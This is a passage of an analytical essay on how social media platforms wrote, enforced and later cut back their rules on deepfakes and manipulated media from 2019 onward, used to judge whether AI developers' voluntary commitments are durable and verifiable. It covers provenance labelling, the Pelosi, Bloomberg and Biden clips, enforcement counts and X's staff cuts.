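# What platform rules on synthetic media show about voluntary commitments by AI developers

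## Platform rules, AI developers' commitments, and how to test a promise

Since 2020, large social media platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X have written rules on faked and AI-made images, audio and video, and have rewritten them many times. AI developers, the companies that build and release AI models, have publicly promised to mark what their models produce, test models for dangerous abilities and keep certain safeguards in place. The platforms' record is longer, and part of it is public. How far its lessons apply to AI developers is a separate question, but the same few terms can describe both records.

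### Synthetic, manipulated, deep and cheap

Synthetic media are images, audio or video that an AI system generated or substantially altered, such as a photorealistic clip of a street that nobody filmed. Manipulated media is a wider class that also includes media edited by ordinary means, such as a photograph from which someone erased a bystander by hand.

A deepfake is synthetic media realistic enough to pass for a record of real people, places or events. The artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe worked with the Israeli startup CannyAI to make a well-known one of Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder. A cheapfake is misleading media made without AI. Paris and Donovan coined the term in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, which lists techniques such as using lookalikes, slowing down or speeding up footage, and passing off footage of one event as another. The reference entry *Cheap fake* gives the example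 of a video of the US politician Nancy Pelosi, slowed down so that she seemed drunk.

The borders between these classes are less clear than the definitions suggest. Paris and Donovan defined deepfakes in terms of human bodies and faces. The EU's AI Act also covers objects, places and events, provided the content would falsely appear authentic or truthful. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examines the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on this definition. Under the guidelines, the thing shown only has to be something that could plausibly exist, so an invented flood can count, but a dragon generally does not. Replacing an object in a picture counts as manipulation, while cropping and colour correction do not. Many everyday uses of AI fall somewhere in between, and *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) gives automatic subtitles, synthetic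 voice correction, edited backgrounds and beauty filters as examples. Every rule on synthetic media has to include or exclude such uses, and that choice determines how much the company has promised.

### Labels, watermarks and signed records

An AI label is a notice to users, applied by the creator or the platform, that a post was made or altered with AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that in August 2026 TikTok and X showed all their AI labels directly, while YouTube and Instagram put some only in the post's description, one or two clicks away. A label concerns how a post was made, not whether it is misleading.

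A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. It can be visible, like a logo in a corner, or hidden, so that only software can read it. OpenAI began adding SynthID, a hidden watermark from Google DeepMind, to images in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Because a watermark is part of the pixels or the sound, it can survive a screenshot that would destroy any information stored alongside them. But it can hold very little data, and people can sometimes remove or forge it.

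A provenance signal is machine-readable information, in or attached to a file, that shows how the file was made. Hidden watermarks are one form. The most elaborate is the signed record defined by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, and shown to users as Content Credentials. The tool that creates an image writes a short record of what it did, when, and whether AI was involved. It then computes a hash, a code that changes if the file is altered even slightly, and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. Other software can use the matching public key to check that neither the image nor the record has changed since.

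The check is strong but narrow. C2PA stresses that credentials do not establish whether content is true, and IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, points out that software reading them does not detect AI but only extracts what the creator or publisher put there. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) also warns that a screenshot, or a re-export through the wrong tool, can strip the credentials. A missing signal therefore proves little, and OpenAI lists five innocent reasons why its public checker might find nothing in a file that its models generated. Adoption is also optional. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme.

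### What a working rule needs

Suppose a video platform called Harbour publishes a rule that users must label realistic AI video of real people, and says it will remove any such video that lacks a label. *SoK: Content Moderation in Social Media* (Singhal et al., 2022) divides moderation into written policies, detection and enforcement. Splitting these further, into six stages, makes it easier to see where Harbour's promise could fail.

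Testing a promise starts with its written scope. Harbour's rule does not cover cheapfakes or still images, however misleading they are. Real rules often have such gaps. In August 2026, for example, Instagram required users to label photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, but not images.

Harbour must next find the videos that users did not label. It can look for provenance signals, which works only if the generator attached one and it is still there when the video reaches Harbour. It can run classifiers, programs trained to recognise AI output, which make many mistakes. Or it can wait for users to report videos. A platform with a good rule but no detection method will catch unlabelled videos only by chance, and outsiders may not know which methods a platform has. X named no detection method on its pages when Rijsbosch and colleagues inspected them.

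A person or a program then has to decide whether a given video falls under the rule, and some videos are wrongly included while others are missed. Sekwenz cites research on an older TikTok scheme that put warning labels on COVID-19 videos. Of the videos the researchers checked by hand, 37.3% had a warning although their information was benign, and 7.7% were harmful or misleading but had no warning.

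*Platforms' Policies on AI-Manipulated and Generated Misinformation* (Miguel, 2023) compared five platforms and found sanctions of increasing severity: labels, reduced distribution, loss of advertising income, strikes against the account, and removal. Some promises left the sanction unspecified. Meta, for example, had just announced penalties for advertisers who failed to disclose digitally altered political ads, but did not say what the penalties were.

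An appeal lets a creator contest a mistake. It also gives the platform evidence about its error rate, which the platform would otherwise have to seek out.

Outsiders depend on the public reporting stage. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) obliges platforms to file a statement of reasons for their moderation decisions in a public database, which is more than most of the world gets. But the database counts statements rather than posts, and Sekwenz cautions that a low number of reported labels cannot establish how often a platform actually applies them.

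### How common such rules are

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) conducted the broadest survey, *Governance of AI-Generated Content*. Between April and June 2025, they collected the policy pages, help pages and announcements of 40 popular platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, Stack Overflow and Pornhub, and coded every passage about AI-generated content. (One author works at Google, which owns YouTube.) Of the 40 platforms, 27 had explicit rules or practices for such content, and the other 13 relied on their general rules.

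| What the platforms' own pages describe | Platforms, of 40 |
|---|---|
| Any explicit governance of AI-generated content | 27 |
| Existing content rules extended to AI-generated content | 25 |
| Disclosure or labelling of AI-generated content | 18 |
| Rules for users on disclosing their use of AI | 14 |
| Automatic labelling by the platform | 13 |
| A definition of AI-generated content or a related term | 9 |
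| Penalties for users who repeatedly fail to disclose | 5 |
| An appeal against a mistaken AI label | 2 |

Far more platforms had a general statement than had the provisions that make a rule work. Two-thirds had something in writing, but only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, described how creators could contest a wrong label. The few definitions of AI-generated content also differed. TikTok's covered anything that machine learning had generated or modified, while Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, counted only works in which AI carried out all or most of the production, so a drawing retouched with AI could count as AI-generated on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

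These findings concern stated policy, and Gao and colleagues note that what platforms do may differ from what they claim. Some of the policies have also changed since the study. According to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), on 27 May 2026 YouTube began automatically labeling synthetic videos that it detected and the uploader had not disclosed. By August 2026, X let users label their own AI content but still did not require them to.

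### Voluntary commitments, and who makes them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. AI developers have made several sets of these commitments, including those the White House secured in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. Many developers have also published a frontier safety framework, a policy that states which safeguards they will apply if their models have dangerous capabilities.

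*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives arguments for and against voluntary commitments. They let companies try different ways of reaching a goal without organising everything around legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. But there is no penalty for non-compliance and often no monitoring. A company may decline to sign. If it does sign, it gets credit for the announcement even if it then does nothing, does only part of what it promised, or acts in a way that outsiders can't see.

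A developer's commitment is about the developer's own conduct, whereas a platform rule explicitly binds users, and the company's promise to enforce it is mostly implied. In the EU, that promise has some legal backing because the DSA obliges platforms to enforce their own terms.

Several companies both run platforms and develop AI. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads and builds the Meta AI tools. Google owns YouTube and builds Gemini. X has Grok, and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, makes CapCut, a video editor with AI generation built in. Microsoft develops models and owns LinkedIn. OpenAI also briefly did both with Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reports that Sora went viral in autumn 2025 and that OpenAI announced the app's closure the following March. Anthropic is only a developer. The overlap is wider if one counts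 every platform that offers its users an AI tool, as 17 of the 40 in Gao and colleagues' sample did, but a platform can offer a tool without building the model behind it.

### Two tests: durable and verifiable

A promise is durable if it is still in force, and still has staff and funding, after the owner, the market or the politics has changed. A rule that stays on the website after the company has dismissed the people who applied it is in force only on paper. A promise is untested if the company has not yet faced a new owner, strong competition or a hostile government. A promise has not failed if it lapses because a law has replaced it. The companies that signed the White House commitments, for example, intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

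A promise is verifiable if outsiders can check it without relying on the company's word. This idea owes much to Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), who defined verifiable claims in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* as falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine. They observed that people outside an AI developer often struggle to tell whether it acts on its stated principles. They compared this with aviation, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around aviation safety, rather than the manufacturer's publicity.

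Whether a promise can be tested depends partly on its wording. No evidence could prove "We take synthetic media seriously" false, but anyone with an account can test "Every image from our model carries a Content Credential" by generating an image and opening it in a free checker. Rijsbosch and colleagues did much the same with ten AI tools, then uploaded the files to four platforms to see which ones added a label.

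Outsiders also need access to test a promise. The same researchers had to scrape the platforms' pages to study labels on ordinary posts, because the official data access for researchers omits AI labels. Other promises are even harder to check from outside, such as how well a developer guards its model weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy of the model. Wang and colleagues accept that security may be a fair reason for not disclosing this. The developer may be sincere and keep its promise well, but the promise still fails the test. A company's own enforcement statistics, however detailed, also fail unless someone else can check them.

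### Three kinds of reversal

A company can go back on a promise by withdrawing it, narrowing its wording, or keeping the text but no longer enforcing it. Suppose Harbour, the company in the earlier example, employs forty reviewers to enforce its rule on AI video. Each spring, researchers post a hundred unlabelled test videos, and Harbour removes eighty of them.

Deleting the rule would be the most visible way for Harbour to reverse it, and anyone who saved the old page could prove that the rule had existed.

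Harbour might instead change "real people" to "candidates for office in the month before an election". It could still truthfully say that it has a rule on AI video, and only a reader who compared the two versions would notice that the rule no longer protects most of the people it used to. Narrowing is sometimes hard to classify, because companies often loosen one part of a rule as they tighten another. If Harbour started labelling unlabelled videos instead of removing them, but also extended the rule to still images, it would weaken the sanction and widen the scope, and the record would need a separate entry for each change.

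Harbour might instead keep the rule's wording but cut its reviewers from forty to four, and the next spring remove ten of the hundred test videos. Unless Harbour publishes its staffing or a former employee talks, that test is the only evidence outsiders have that enforcement has weakened, since a user who looks up the rule will find the same text as the year before.

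## The first rules and their first tests, 2019 to 2022

Most of the rules that platforms later narrowed, dropped or stopped enforcing date from the first months of 2020. They followed heavy criticism of Facebook and Twitter (renamed X in 2023) for leaving up a slowed video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The video spread widely on Facebook in May 2019, and Rudy Giuliani, President Trump's personal lawyer, shared it with a comment asking what was wrong with her. YouTube was the first large platform to take it down, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *因應美國總統大選,YouTube拿出辦法對付選戰亂象*, which cites *WIRED*. Facebook later said it had moved too slowly to limit the video's reach (BNN Bloomberg, 2020).

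By the end of 2019 Congress was taking an interest in deepfakes and a presidential election was close. Facebook announced its new rule on 6 January 2020, and two days later Monika Bickert, its vice president for global policy management, explained it to a House subcommittee. Newcomb (2020), in *Facebook Deepfake Video Ban May Set Off ‘Cat and Mouse’ Game*, described the rule as an attempt to show regulators that the company was acting before the vote. Reddit and TikTok changed their own rules at about the same time. YouTube published its policy on 3 February, the day of the Iowa caucuses that open the presidential primaries, and Twitter followed a day later.

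The companies had seen few deepfakes by then. Bickert called such videos "relatively rare". Social Media Today reported that Reddit described impersonation as one of the rarest complaints it received, and said it wanted to guard against things it might see later, such as malicious deepfakes of politicians. So the rules were partly a precaution and partly a response to pressure from politicians. That pressure could later ease or change direction.

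### What Facebook and Twitter promised

Facebook's announcement, reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces ban on manipulated media* (2020), set two conditions, and a video had to meet both before Facebook would remove it:

- Someone had edited or synthesised the video, beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, in ways that an average person would not notice and that would probably mislead that person into thinking someone in the video had said words they never said.
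- The video was the product of AI that merged, replaced or superimposed content so that the result looked authentic.

Parody and satire were exempt. So were videos that someone had edited only to leave out words or change their order.

The rule therefore covered only videos that used AI to misrepresent what someone said. It left out photographs, audio recordings, ordinary editing and faked actions, and Facebook sent most of these to its fact-checkers. The company had more than 50 fact-checking partners working in over 40 languages, according to *Testimony of Monika Bickert* (Bickert, 2020). When a partner rated a video false or partly false, Facebook reduced its distribution and refused to run it as an ad, and it put a warning screen over videos rated false. Facebook would thus remove a deepfaked speech but leave a misleading edit up, with a warning only if a fact-checker had rated it false.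 Pages that kept sharing false material lost reach and eventually advertising income.

In Facebook's published standards, both of the rule's conditions depend on what an average person would be misled "to believe" (Meta, 2020; the company took that name in 2021). Read literally, the rule covers a video only if it would mislead viewers into believing that it was made with AI. Nobody can have meant this, and the January announcement was clearer, but the wording suggests that little care went into the text that moderators and users were supposed to rely on. In 2024, the Oversight Board, the outside panel that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, called the rule incoherent.

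Twitter took longer and consulted the public. Its November 2019 draft proposed notices beside misleading tweets, warnings before people shared them, and links to explanations (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Twitter releases draft policy on deepfakes & manipulated media*, 2019). More than 6,500 people responded. Roth, Twitter's head of site integrity, and Achuthan, a product manager, announced the final rule in February 2020. It prohibited the deceptive sharing of synthetic or manipulated media likely to cause harm. Staff were to ask three questions about a tweet.

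Staff first had to decide whether the media were synthetic or manipulated. An edit counted if it fundamentally changed the composition, sequence, timing or framing. Staff also looked for added or missing frames, sound or subtitles, and for fabricated depictions of a real person. These criteria covered cheapfakes and deepfakes, in both pictures and video.

Twitter then considered whether the content was shared deceptively. It judged this from context, namely the text of the tweet, the file's metadata, the user's profile and any websites linked there. Finally, it asked whether the content was likely to affect public safety or cause serious harm. Its examples were threats to someone's physical safety, mass violence or widespread unrest, and threats to people's privacy or to their ability to speak or take part in civic life, including voter suppression.

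The answers determined the sanction. In *Twitter's enforcement inconsistency undermines its efforts at policy reforms*, written for the progressive watchdog Media Matters, Molloy (2020) listed most of the combinations from Twitter's chart. The first row below follows from a general clause in the announcement.

| Synthetic or manipulated | Shared deceptively | Likely to cause serious harm | What Twitter would do |
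|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | May label |
| Yes | Yes | No | Likely to label |
| Yes | No | Yes | Likely to label, may remove |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Very likely to remove |

In most cases Twitter would also warn people before they retweeted or liked a labelled tweet, make the tweet less visible, and link to an explanation.

Molloy complained that "may", "likely" and "very likely" confused users and probably Twitter's own staff. Twitter had also promised only that it was "likely" to act, so an outsider who found a deceptive clip without a label could not prove that the company had broken its rule. Facebook's promise, "we will remove", was much firmer but covered a much smaller class of videos.

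### The other platforms

YouTube (2020) presented its rule as an application of its existing policy on deceptive practices. It would remove content that had been "technically manipulated or doctored" in a misleading way and might pose a serious risk of "egregious harm". Its example was a video altered to make a government official appear dead. The rule did not cover clips merely taken out of context.

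Reddit put manipulated media under a wider ban on impersonation. The policy text quoted in Adweek's *Reddit updates its policies on impersonation deepfakes* covers deepfakes and other manipulated content "presented to mislead", along with fake accounts and imitation web domains. The Irish Times' *Reddit bans misleading deepfakes ahead of US presidential election* adds forged election notices and fake articles under real journalists' names. A separate Reddit rule already covered pornographic deepfakes.

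In January 2020, TikTok banned "manipulated content meant to cause harm", according to Social Media Today. In August, it changed the rule to cover synthetic or manipulated content that misled users by distorting the truth of events in a way that "could cause harm", so moderators no longer had to establish what the creator had intended. Pappas, then TikTok's general manager in the US, announced the change in *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok* (2020) and described it as a clarification of guidelines that already covered such content broadly, although the written rule had become broader.

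| Platform and date of text | Scope | Test | Sanction | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, January 2020 | Video made or altered with AI | An average person would not notice, and would believe someone said words they did not say | Removal | Parody and satire; edits that only omit or reorder words |
| Twitter, February 2020 | Synthetic or manipulated media of any kind | Alteration, deceptive sharing, serious harm | Label, warning, reduced visibility or removal | None in the announcement |
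| YouTube, February 2020 | Technically manipulated or doctored content | Misleads users and may pose a serious risk of egregious harm | Removal | Clips only taken out of context |
| Reddit, January 2020 | Deepfakes and other manipulated content, within a ban on impersonation | Presented to mislead, or falsely attributed to someone | Not allowed; no specific penalty in the rule's text | Satire and parody, judged in context |
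| TikTok, August 2020 | Synthetic or manipulated content | Distorts the truth of events in a way that could cause harm | Removal, account bans or reduced visibility | None in the announcement |

The announcements gave few details about detection. A Twitter spokesperson told The Hill (*Twitter to label, remove manipulated media*) that the company would assess content that users flagged but would not look for manipulated media itself. TikTok said it used both technology and human moderators and looked for misinformation proactively. Facebook was still sponsoring a public contest to build better deepfake detectors when its ban took effect.

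### Four clips under two rules

Three real clips and an invented one show how differently the Facebook and Twitter rules worked.

The Pelosi video meets neither of Facebook's conditions for removal. She had spoken every word in it, only faster, and slowing a clip requires no AI, so the rule Facebook wrote after the Pelosi affair would have left the video up. Twitter's rule lists changes of timing as a kind of manipulation, and a tweet offering the clip as evidence that Pelosi was drunk shares it deceptively. Ridicule is not on the list of serious harms, so Twitter would probably label the video. Yoel Roth told reporters in February 2020 that Twitter would label it at a minimum, and might remove particular tweets whose text was deliberately misleading and likely to cause harm.

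Michael Bloomberg's campaign for the Democratic nomination posted the second clip in February 2020, after a televised debate. Bloomberg had remarked that he was the only candidate on the stage who had started a business. The campaign stretched the pause that followed, cut in the faces of his silent rivals and added the sound of crickets. Facebook's rule does not cover the clip, since nobody in it says anything false, the editing was ordinary, and the campaign could also claim it was satire. Twitter's rule does, because the campaign changed the timing and added sound, and the February announcement had no exemption for jokes. It is arguable whether the clip was deceptive, since some viewers would laugh at the crickets and still believe the silence was that long. ABC News, in a story linked from Chambers (2020), *Twitter's 1st 'manipulated media' post?*, reported that the clip would count as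 manipulated media under Twitter's new rule. But Twitter did not start applying labels until 5 March. According to Fox Business' *Twitter starts flagging 'manipulated media'*, neither Twitter nor Facebook had labelled the edited videos that Bloomberg and Trump had posted.

The third clip appeared on the evening of 7 March, two days after Twitter's rule took effect. Dan Scavino, the White House director of social media, tweeted part of a speech Joe Biden had given in Missouri. In the clip, Biden seemed to tell Democrats that they could only re-elect Donald Trump. His full sentence continued "if in fact we get engaged in this circular firing squad here", and was a plea for a positive campaign. Trump retweeted the clip and posted it on Facebook.

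Facebook's manipulated-media rule did not apply to this clip, because the rule exempted edits that omit words and no AI was involved. Under Twitter's rule, cutting a sentence in half changed its framing, and the tweet presented the result as Biden's message. Roth had already told reporters that Twitter would act on "selective editing" when he discussed an earlier Biden clip, which someone had cut to make Biden sound like a white nationalist. The new clip posed no obvious threat to safety or voting, so the chart again points to a label.

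Twitter did label the tweet, apparently for the first time under the new rule, but only late on Sunday 8 March. Chambers, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the video had more than five million views by then. The label also malfunctioned. It appeared in people's timelines but not when they opened the tweet itself, and it showed under only some retweets. Scavino insisted that the video "was NOT manipulated", and the Trump campaign's digital director argued that Biden really had said the words.

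By Monday, Facebook, acting through its fact-checkers, had put a "partly false" notice on the video on Scavino's and Trump's pages, reduced its distribution and begun warning people who tried to share it. Copies that other users had posted carried no notice. Tubefilter's *Twitter, Facebook Target Trump Campaign’s Latest Biden Video* reports that the notice came after Biden's campaign manager had publicly accused the company of putting money first. Asked about the two-day delay, Facebook said its fact-checkers were independent and chose when to check something.

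Facebook did not let fact-checkers rate politicians' own claims, but it could flag a link, photo or video that a fact-checker had already debunked elsewhere (Funke, 2020, *How Facebook, TikTok are addressing misinformation before Election Day*). The notice on Trump's page also depended on this distinction, since he could have typed the same false claim about Biden without getting one. Twitter and TikTok applied their misinformation rules to politicians as well as other users.

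For the fourth clip, suppose someone uses AI to make a convincing video in which a candidate, Ruth Calder, appears to announce two days before the vote that she has withdrawn and that her supporters should stay at home. Facebook would remove the video, because it wrote its rule for cases like this, where AI makes someone appear to say things she didn't say and an average viewer would not notice. Twitter would probably remove it too, since it is a fabricated depiction of a real person, presented as genuine and used to keep people from voting.

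Small changes to the clip again produce different results under the two rules. If the AI-made Calder silently hits a police officer, Facebook's rule no longer applies, because she says nothing. It also doesn't apply if the withdrawal speech circulates as a sound recording. Twitter's rule covers both versions. If the person posting the video writes that it is an AI demonstration, the answer to Twitter's second question changes and a label becomes more likely. Neither of Facebook's conditions mentions captions.

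Twitter struggled to apply its broader test consistently. At the end of July 2020 a Facebook user posted another slowed video of Pelosi, made from a press conference in May, and it spread to other platforms. After CNN asked about it, Twitter removed at least one copy. A week later Molloy found others still on Twitter, some with the "manipulated media" label and some without. Some of this variation may have been correct under the rule, because the text of each tweet mattered. But the differences in text do not explain why some copies had no label, since Roth had promised one for any sharing of the original Pelosi video.

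The March label had already brought accusations of bias. According to Axios' *Why labeling misinformation on social media can be so tricky* (2020), some conservatives said that Twitter had not labelled other campaigns' videos. At least the Bloomberg clip had no label because it came out before Twitter introduced them, but a user comparing the two tweets would not have known that.

### Arguments over a narrow rule

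The Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, compared the new rules as they appeared. In its first comparison, it called Facebook's rule "extremely narrow" and pointed to a video of the CNN reporter Jim Acosta, sped up so that he seemed to push a White House aide aside aggressively. The clip fell outside Facebook's rule both because it showed an action and because the editing was ordinary. The Alliance also objected to the exemption for omitted and reordered words, which would let people splice a speech into something its speaker never meant. The comparison was published in January, less than two months before the Biden clip appeared.

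In its second comparison, which added YouTube, the Alliance for Securing Democracy found that YouTube had defined neither manipulated media nor egregious harm. One of YouTube's examples was a recirculated ten-year-old video of ballot-box stuffing, even though its rule excluded clips taken out of context. The Alliance viewed Twitter more favorably because it had considered harm and context, but thought Twitter's criteria were subjective and wanted all the companies to explain their decisions more openly.

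WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, advised Facebook while the company was drafting the rule. WITNESS (2020) praised Facebook for acting early but saw obvious gaps. Facebook exempted satire without saying how it would identify it, which worried activists in countries where officials might call an embarrassing video misinformation. WITNESS also asked platforms generally for a clear appeals process and enough staff outside the US and Europe. African activists had told the organisation that Twitter had no regional office on the continent and Facebook had only a small team. WITNESS noted that deepfakes had so far been used almost entirely to make non-consensual pornography of women, a harm mostly left out of the election-year debate.

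Not all of these criticisms called for more removal. WITNESS warned that excessive takedowns could erase evidence of war crimes, and some of the fact-checkers it spoke to wanted false videos left up so they could debunk them.

Facebook gave a similar reason for leaving most manipulated media in place. Hyperallergic's *Critics Say Facebook's Measures to Limit Manipulated Videos Are Insufficient* quotes Bickert's argument that if Facebook removed every video its fact-checkers rated false, people would still find the videos elsewhere, without the label. In her testimony she said the rule was meant to stop "the most sophisticated attempts to mislead people". Twitter cited its consultation, in which nearly nine in ten respondents found warning labels acceptable, but only 55% of those in the US would accept removing all misleading altered media. Opponents of removal mentioned free expression and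 censorship. The respondents had chosen to answer, so these figures are weak evidence of what users in general thought.

Bickert's argument is a reasonable case for labelling, but it doesn't explain why Facebook removed deepfakes instead of labelling them, since a removed deepfake also remains available elsewhere. A better reason is that viewers may be unable to recognise a good deepfake. But the Pelosi video had fooled plenty of people without any AI, and Facebook's first condition already excluded edits that an average person would notice. Requiring AI as well exempted manual edits that were hard to spot, and Bickert gave no reason for exempting them.

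A narrow rule has the practical advantage that moderators need less discretion to apply it. Twitter's rule covered far more of the misleading media that people were sharing, but it required moderators to judge context and harm for every tweet. Such judgements can be expected to produce uneven treatment like that of the second Pelosi video. Axios' *Twitter sets high bar for taking down deepfakes* (2020) noted that even this broad rule had narrow grounds for removal and was unlikely to satisfy Biden or Pelosi.

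Facebook's critics argued that simple edits made up most of the manipulated media on the platform, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook announces new policy on deepfakes & other manipulated media* (2020). If so, Facebook reserved its strictest sanction, a ban, for deepfakes, the less common kind. Political deepfakes also did not become the threat that many had expected in 2020 (*Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections: what (did not) happen*, 2021). A company can easily keep a promise for years if the situation it covers seldom arises, so the fact that Facebook's ban remained in force through the election is weak evidence that it was durable.

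### Very few counts

Outsiders can collect the warning labels that a platform puts on posts. *I Won the Election!* (Zannettou, 2021) contains the only substantial outside count of Twitter's manipulated-media labels from the period. In December 2020, Zannettou downloaded the recent tweets of the roughly 168,000 verified accounts with the most followers and extracted every warning label that Twitter had placed below a tweet. The data also included tweets from some unverified users whom these accounts had quoted or retweeted. Of the 2,244 labelled tweets, 196 (8.7%) were labelled "Manipulated media". The most common label, on 1,305 tweets, was a notice that a claim about election fraud was disputed.

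Twitter was therefore using the rule, and the label appeared throughout November and December, while some of the election labels were used for only about a week. But 196 is far from a total for the year, because nearly all the tweets in the wider dataset come from the last two months of 2020, and the dataset leaves out most ordinary users and anything Twitter had removed. Zannettou also did not measure how many manipulated clips went unlabeled, which is needed to judge enforcement. The study does describe labels on tweets that did not deserve them, and questionable tweets that had none.

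TikTok published larger numbers, but they are less informative about manipulated media. Beckerman and Han, two TikTok executives, reported that in the first half of 2020 TikTok had removed 41,820 US videos under its rules on misinformation and disinformation. *TikTok's H2 2020 Transparency Report* (Beckerman and Han, 2021) gave a figure of 347,225 US videos removed in the second half for "election misinformation, disinformation, or manipulated media", about 3% of everything TikTok removed there in that period. The announcement does not separate the three categories, so the number of manipulated videos could be a few hundred or a hundred thousand. The apparent eightfold rise is also weak evidence about manipulated media, because TikTok changed the category, the rule and its fact-checking partnerships between the two periods, and the second period included the election.

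In its summary for the first half of 2021, Twitter reported that it had required users to remove 4.7 million tweets, but this total covers all its rules, from abuse to manipulated media.

There appears to be no public count of how many items Facebook, YouTube or Reddit acted on under their manipulated-media rules between 2020 and 2022. Facebook did count other kinds of enforcement. In the same testimony that introduced the deepfake ban, Bickert told Congress that the company had taken down over five billion fake accounts in nine months. Facebook's ban is also harder to check from outside than Twitter's labels, because researchers can't find a deepfake that moderators have removed. Outsiders could sometimes find a video that Facebook had missed, but they couldn't tell even roughly how many deepfakes it removed each year.

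### 321 changes in eighteen months

Platforms were also changing their broader rules quickly in this period. Decode Democracy, a US group that campaigns against online political deception, counted 321 policy changes at nine platforms between 1 August 2019 and 22 January 2021 (*All Change, No Fix*, 2021). Facebook made 110 of them, Twitter 65 and Google 51, excluding YouTube, which made 17. The largest category, with 123 changes, was civic integrity, which covers elections and political advertising. The others were public health, violence and extremism, data policy, platform governance, and users' control over what they see.

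Not all of the 321 changes were to rules on misleading content. The total includes 41 changes to data policy, such as new privacy settings for Facebook groups, and the report has no separate count for manipulated media. Decode Democracy worked from press releases and news reports, and it also counted prominent cases in which a platform enforced a rule it already had.

Decode Democracy's main conclusion was that platforms reacted to crises and public pressure instead of anticipating them. Of Facebook's 33 civic-integrity changes, 27 came after the Iowa caucuses. Facebook did not ban false claims about COVID-19 vaccines until 3 December 2020, less than two weeks before the first Americans received one. The group was campaigning for legislation, and we cannot tell from a count of announcements what the platforms would have done without pressure. But the timing fits that of the manipulated-media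 rules, which came eight months after the Pelosi video, just as the primaries began.

Some of the changes were withdrawals. Facebook banned ads for hand sanitiser and COVID-19 test kits in March 2020 and lifted the ban in August. Twitter rolled back many of its measures against political disinformation soon after the November election. Google ended its pause on political ads less than a month before the runoff elections in Georgia that decided control of the Senate. The companies themselves decided when the emergency was over, although ending a temporary measure on schedule does not break a promise. They made all of these changes under the owners who had written the rules, and none of the five main rules on manipulated media came under a new owner until Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022.

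## New owners, staff cuts and politics: how enforcement was cut back, 2022 to 2025

Twitter began cutting back enforcement before Elon Musk bought it in October 2022. In January of that year, it stopped removing claims that the 2020 US election was stolen, according to Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a month-by-month log from the University of Pittsburgh. Musk's purchase therefore cannot explain every change at the company, but the changes came much faster afterwards.

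### Twitter loses staff and keeps its rule

Musk dismissed Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal, policy and safety, in the month he took over. In November, days before the US midterm elections, the company cut 15% of its trust and safety team, the people who write and enforce content rules. Yoel Roth, who had announced the manipulated-media rule in 2020, resigned the same month. By April 2023, Business Insider had reported that Twitter had fired 80% of its workforce. In September the company, by then called X, cut half of its election integrity team, including the team's leaders.

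None of these figures shows how many people applied the manipulated-media rule. But that rule depended on staff judging the context of each tweet, so it was more vulnerable to the cuts than a rule that software can apply alone. Pitt Cyber also records that in December 2022 Roth's successor described a shift towards automated moderation.

The written rule, meanwhile, became broader in some respects. X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) covered genuine media presented in a false context as well as altered media. It added "widespread confusion on public issues" to the harms that could lead to action, and X said it would "err toward removal" in borderline cases. Other changes weakened the rule. In 2020 Twitter had said it might label manipulated media that were neither deceptive nor harmful, but the 2023 policy required likely harm or confusion before X would act. The policy also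 exempted memes and satire that did not cause "significant confusion" about their authenticity. It was last revised in April 2023, so some of this wording may predate Musk's takeover.

X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* for the last quarter of 2023 states that X had dropped a related policy on misinformation in crises, but still lists the synthetic-media rule among X's policies.

### Volunteers as moderators

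As staff left, the company relied more on Community Notes, which it had launched as Birdwatch in January 2021, before Musk bought it. Volunteers propose short notes on misleading posts, and a note becomes public only if contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Twitter extended the programme worldwide in December 2022 and to images in May 2023, amid concern about deepfakes.

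The volunteers did find synthetic media. *The spread of synthetic media on X* (Corsi, Marino and Wong, 2024) searched the programme's data from December 2022 to September 2023 and identified 556 posts with AI-generated images or video, which together had more than 1.5 billion views. Many were harmless, such as an imaginary Netflix-themed restaurant with 69 million views. About 41% of the posts were political, but the share was 58% among videos. One of the most viewed videos was a deepfake of Joe Biden announcing a military draft. The study could count only posts that a volunteer had already noticed, because it started from the notes.

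The need for agreement makes notes slow, and scarce on divisive subjects. Indicator, a newsletter on online deception, reported an analysis of more than 1,000 notes on false claims about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Only about 9% were attached to a post, on average 15 hours after a volunteer submitted them. Users later deleted 35 of the 83 posts with visible notes, so a note may have some effect once it appears. EFCSN (2025), the European network of fact-checking organisations, cites a 2024 study that found no evidence that introducing Community Notes significantly reduced engagement with misleading tweets. The network's members have an interest in criticising notes, which are the proposed replacement for their work. But the delay alone is a serious weakness when most of a post's views come in the first hours.

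### Twitter leaves the EU code

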